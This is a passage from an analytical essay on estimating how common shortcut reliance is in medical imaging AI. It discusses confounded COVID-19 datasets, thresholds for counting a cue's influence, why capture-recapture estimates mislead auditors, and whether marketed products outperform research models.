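In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained ten network designs on the same combination of image collections, and all ten lost accuracy at outside hospitals. When the team trained networks on positive and negative images from more closely matched sources, the AUC was about 0.80 on both internal and external tests. The design hardly mattered, so the ten results amount to one result about a flawed dataset. A single case gives a lower bound of 2.5% for the share of systems with this problem, whereas counting the networks as ten independent systems would misleadingly give 69%.

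Shared pretrained models make the systems even less independent. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for detecting shortcuts, warns that shortcuts in a pretrained model can spread to many of the tasks that developers adapt it for. If 200 of the 1,000 systems in the invented example shared one pretrained model, a single flaw in it could raise the base rate by anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points, depending on how many systems use the cue. Each developer trains a new final layer, which may ignore it.

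Extrapolating in the other direction is also risky. Pedersen and colleagues caution that shortcuts are specific to a dataset, so their MedCLIP experiments might turn out differently on other images.

### How much influence counts?

The base rate also depends on how strongly a cue must affect a system before we say it relies on that cue. A neural network calculates its output from all the pixels, so almost any change to an image shifts the score slightly. If any measurable influence counted, the base rate would be close to 100% and would mean very little.

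In the skin cancer audit, the colour shift with the largest average effect lowered DeepDerm's output by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall of that size would change the decision only for lesions that had scored between 0.5 and 0.67. The number of such lesions depends on how the scores are distributed. Surgical ink, by contrast, clearly changed many of Moleanalyzer-pro's decisions.

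Measurements from inside a network are even less direct evidence of what its decisions depend on. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined an attention head, a component that controls how much information a network takes from each patch of an image. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays (62%), one head concentrated on a corner of the image, typically one with printed text. On one X-ray, the patch with the text received 68 times as much attention as it would have if the head's attention were spread evenly. But the rest of the network may not use this head's output, so the 62% doesn't measure how many diagnoses depend on the text.

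A practical definition might be that a system relies on a cue if changing the cue reverses at least one in 20 of its decisions. This threshold is arbitrary, but stating one would make audits comparable. The 85% cut-off that Adebayo's team used would exclude many partial shortcuts.

People also disagree about which cues are spurious. DeGrave's thesis cites a later study that found sun damage more often in the skin around melanomas than in the skin around harmless moles. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, so this is a reason to stop counting them as a doubtful feature, at least for classifiers that treat them as a sign of danger. The number of doubtful features would then fall without any change to the classifiers.

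### Why capture-recapture doesn't help

Ecologists often estimate how many animals live in an area without seeing most of them. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the animals. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and in its simplest form the estimate is

total = (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times.

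Two teams of auditors might be treated as the two catches in a capture-recapture estimate, though the comparison may not hold. If each team found ten systems with shortcuts and five were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The teams would have found 15 different systems between them, leaving an estimated five undiscovered.

The method assumes that a system found by one team is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second team. Auditors often violate this assumption because they study whatever they can download. Suppose that 100 systems have shortcuts, of which 20 are public and 80 are products that no outsider can examine. Two teams that each find half of the public ones would get the numbers above. The formula would estimate a total of 20 and miss all 80 private systems.

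Some auditors instead avoid systems with a published flaw, because new results are easier to publish. If the overlap fell from five systems to two, the estimated number of flawed systems would rise from 20 to 50 even though the actual number hadn't changed.

Counting types of cue instead of systems has the same problem. Several teams have reported chest drains, but the later ones knew about the earlier work and went looking for them. The instructions for the AI agents mentioned above even included drains. It's also unclear when two findings are the same. If a hospital has only one scanner, one team might report that a network recognises the hospital and another that it recognises the scanner.

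More elaborate versions of the method can allow for some of this dependence, but they require several searches with good records of what each team examined. Modelling cannot recover information about products that nobody could test. Auditing a random sample of 60 systems would be much more useful. If half had a detectable shortcut, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, before correcting for shortcuts the audits missed.

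### Are marketed products safer than research models?

Most of the known cases are research models, and there are decent reasons to expect marketed products to do better. A company can afford to collect images from many hospitals and have specialists label possible cues, as Annalise CXR's developers did with drains, and it may lose customers if its product fails.

Some older products also could not have learned a shortcut. The M1000 ImageChecker, a mammography system that the FDA approved in 1998, followed hand-written rules. It marked clusters of at least three bright spots and groups of lines that radiated from a common point. An irrelevant speck could cause a false mark, but the system could not have learned to rely on a hospital's marker from training data. Including such products in the denominator makes the base rate lower than it would be for neural networks alone.

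Direct evidence that companies' products perform better is weak. In the macular degeneration review, studies involving a vendor reported higher specificity than the others (0.96 against 0.88) and slightly higher sensitivity (0.93 against 0.89), but neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, they could mean that vendors have better algorithms or choose easier tests.

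There is also evidence on the other side. A review by DeGrave and two colleagues, summarised in his thesis, found that developers had tested most US medical AI devices on past images, and that some seemed to have used only internal tests. The Ontario hospital's experience shows that a developer's figures can be far from local results. When researchers changed only the cue, two systems already on the market, Moleanalyzer-pro and the phone app Scanoma, changed their outputs. Those are two of a very large number of deployed systems, and researchers probably chose them partly because they could get access to them.

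The argument from better testing is strongest for well-known cues. Competent makers of chest X-ray software now know to check for drains, so a current product is probably less likely to depend on them than a copy of CheXNet. The argument is much weaker for cues that nobody has described, because a company can't label or remove a cue it doesn't know about. Training on data from more hospitals will reduce reliance on some of those cues, but not on one that accompanies the disease at nearly every hospital, such as signs that a doctor has already started treatment.
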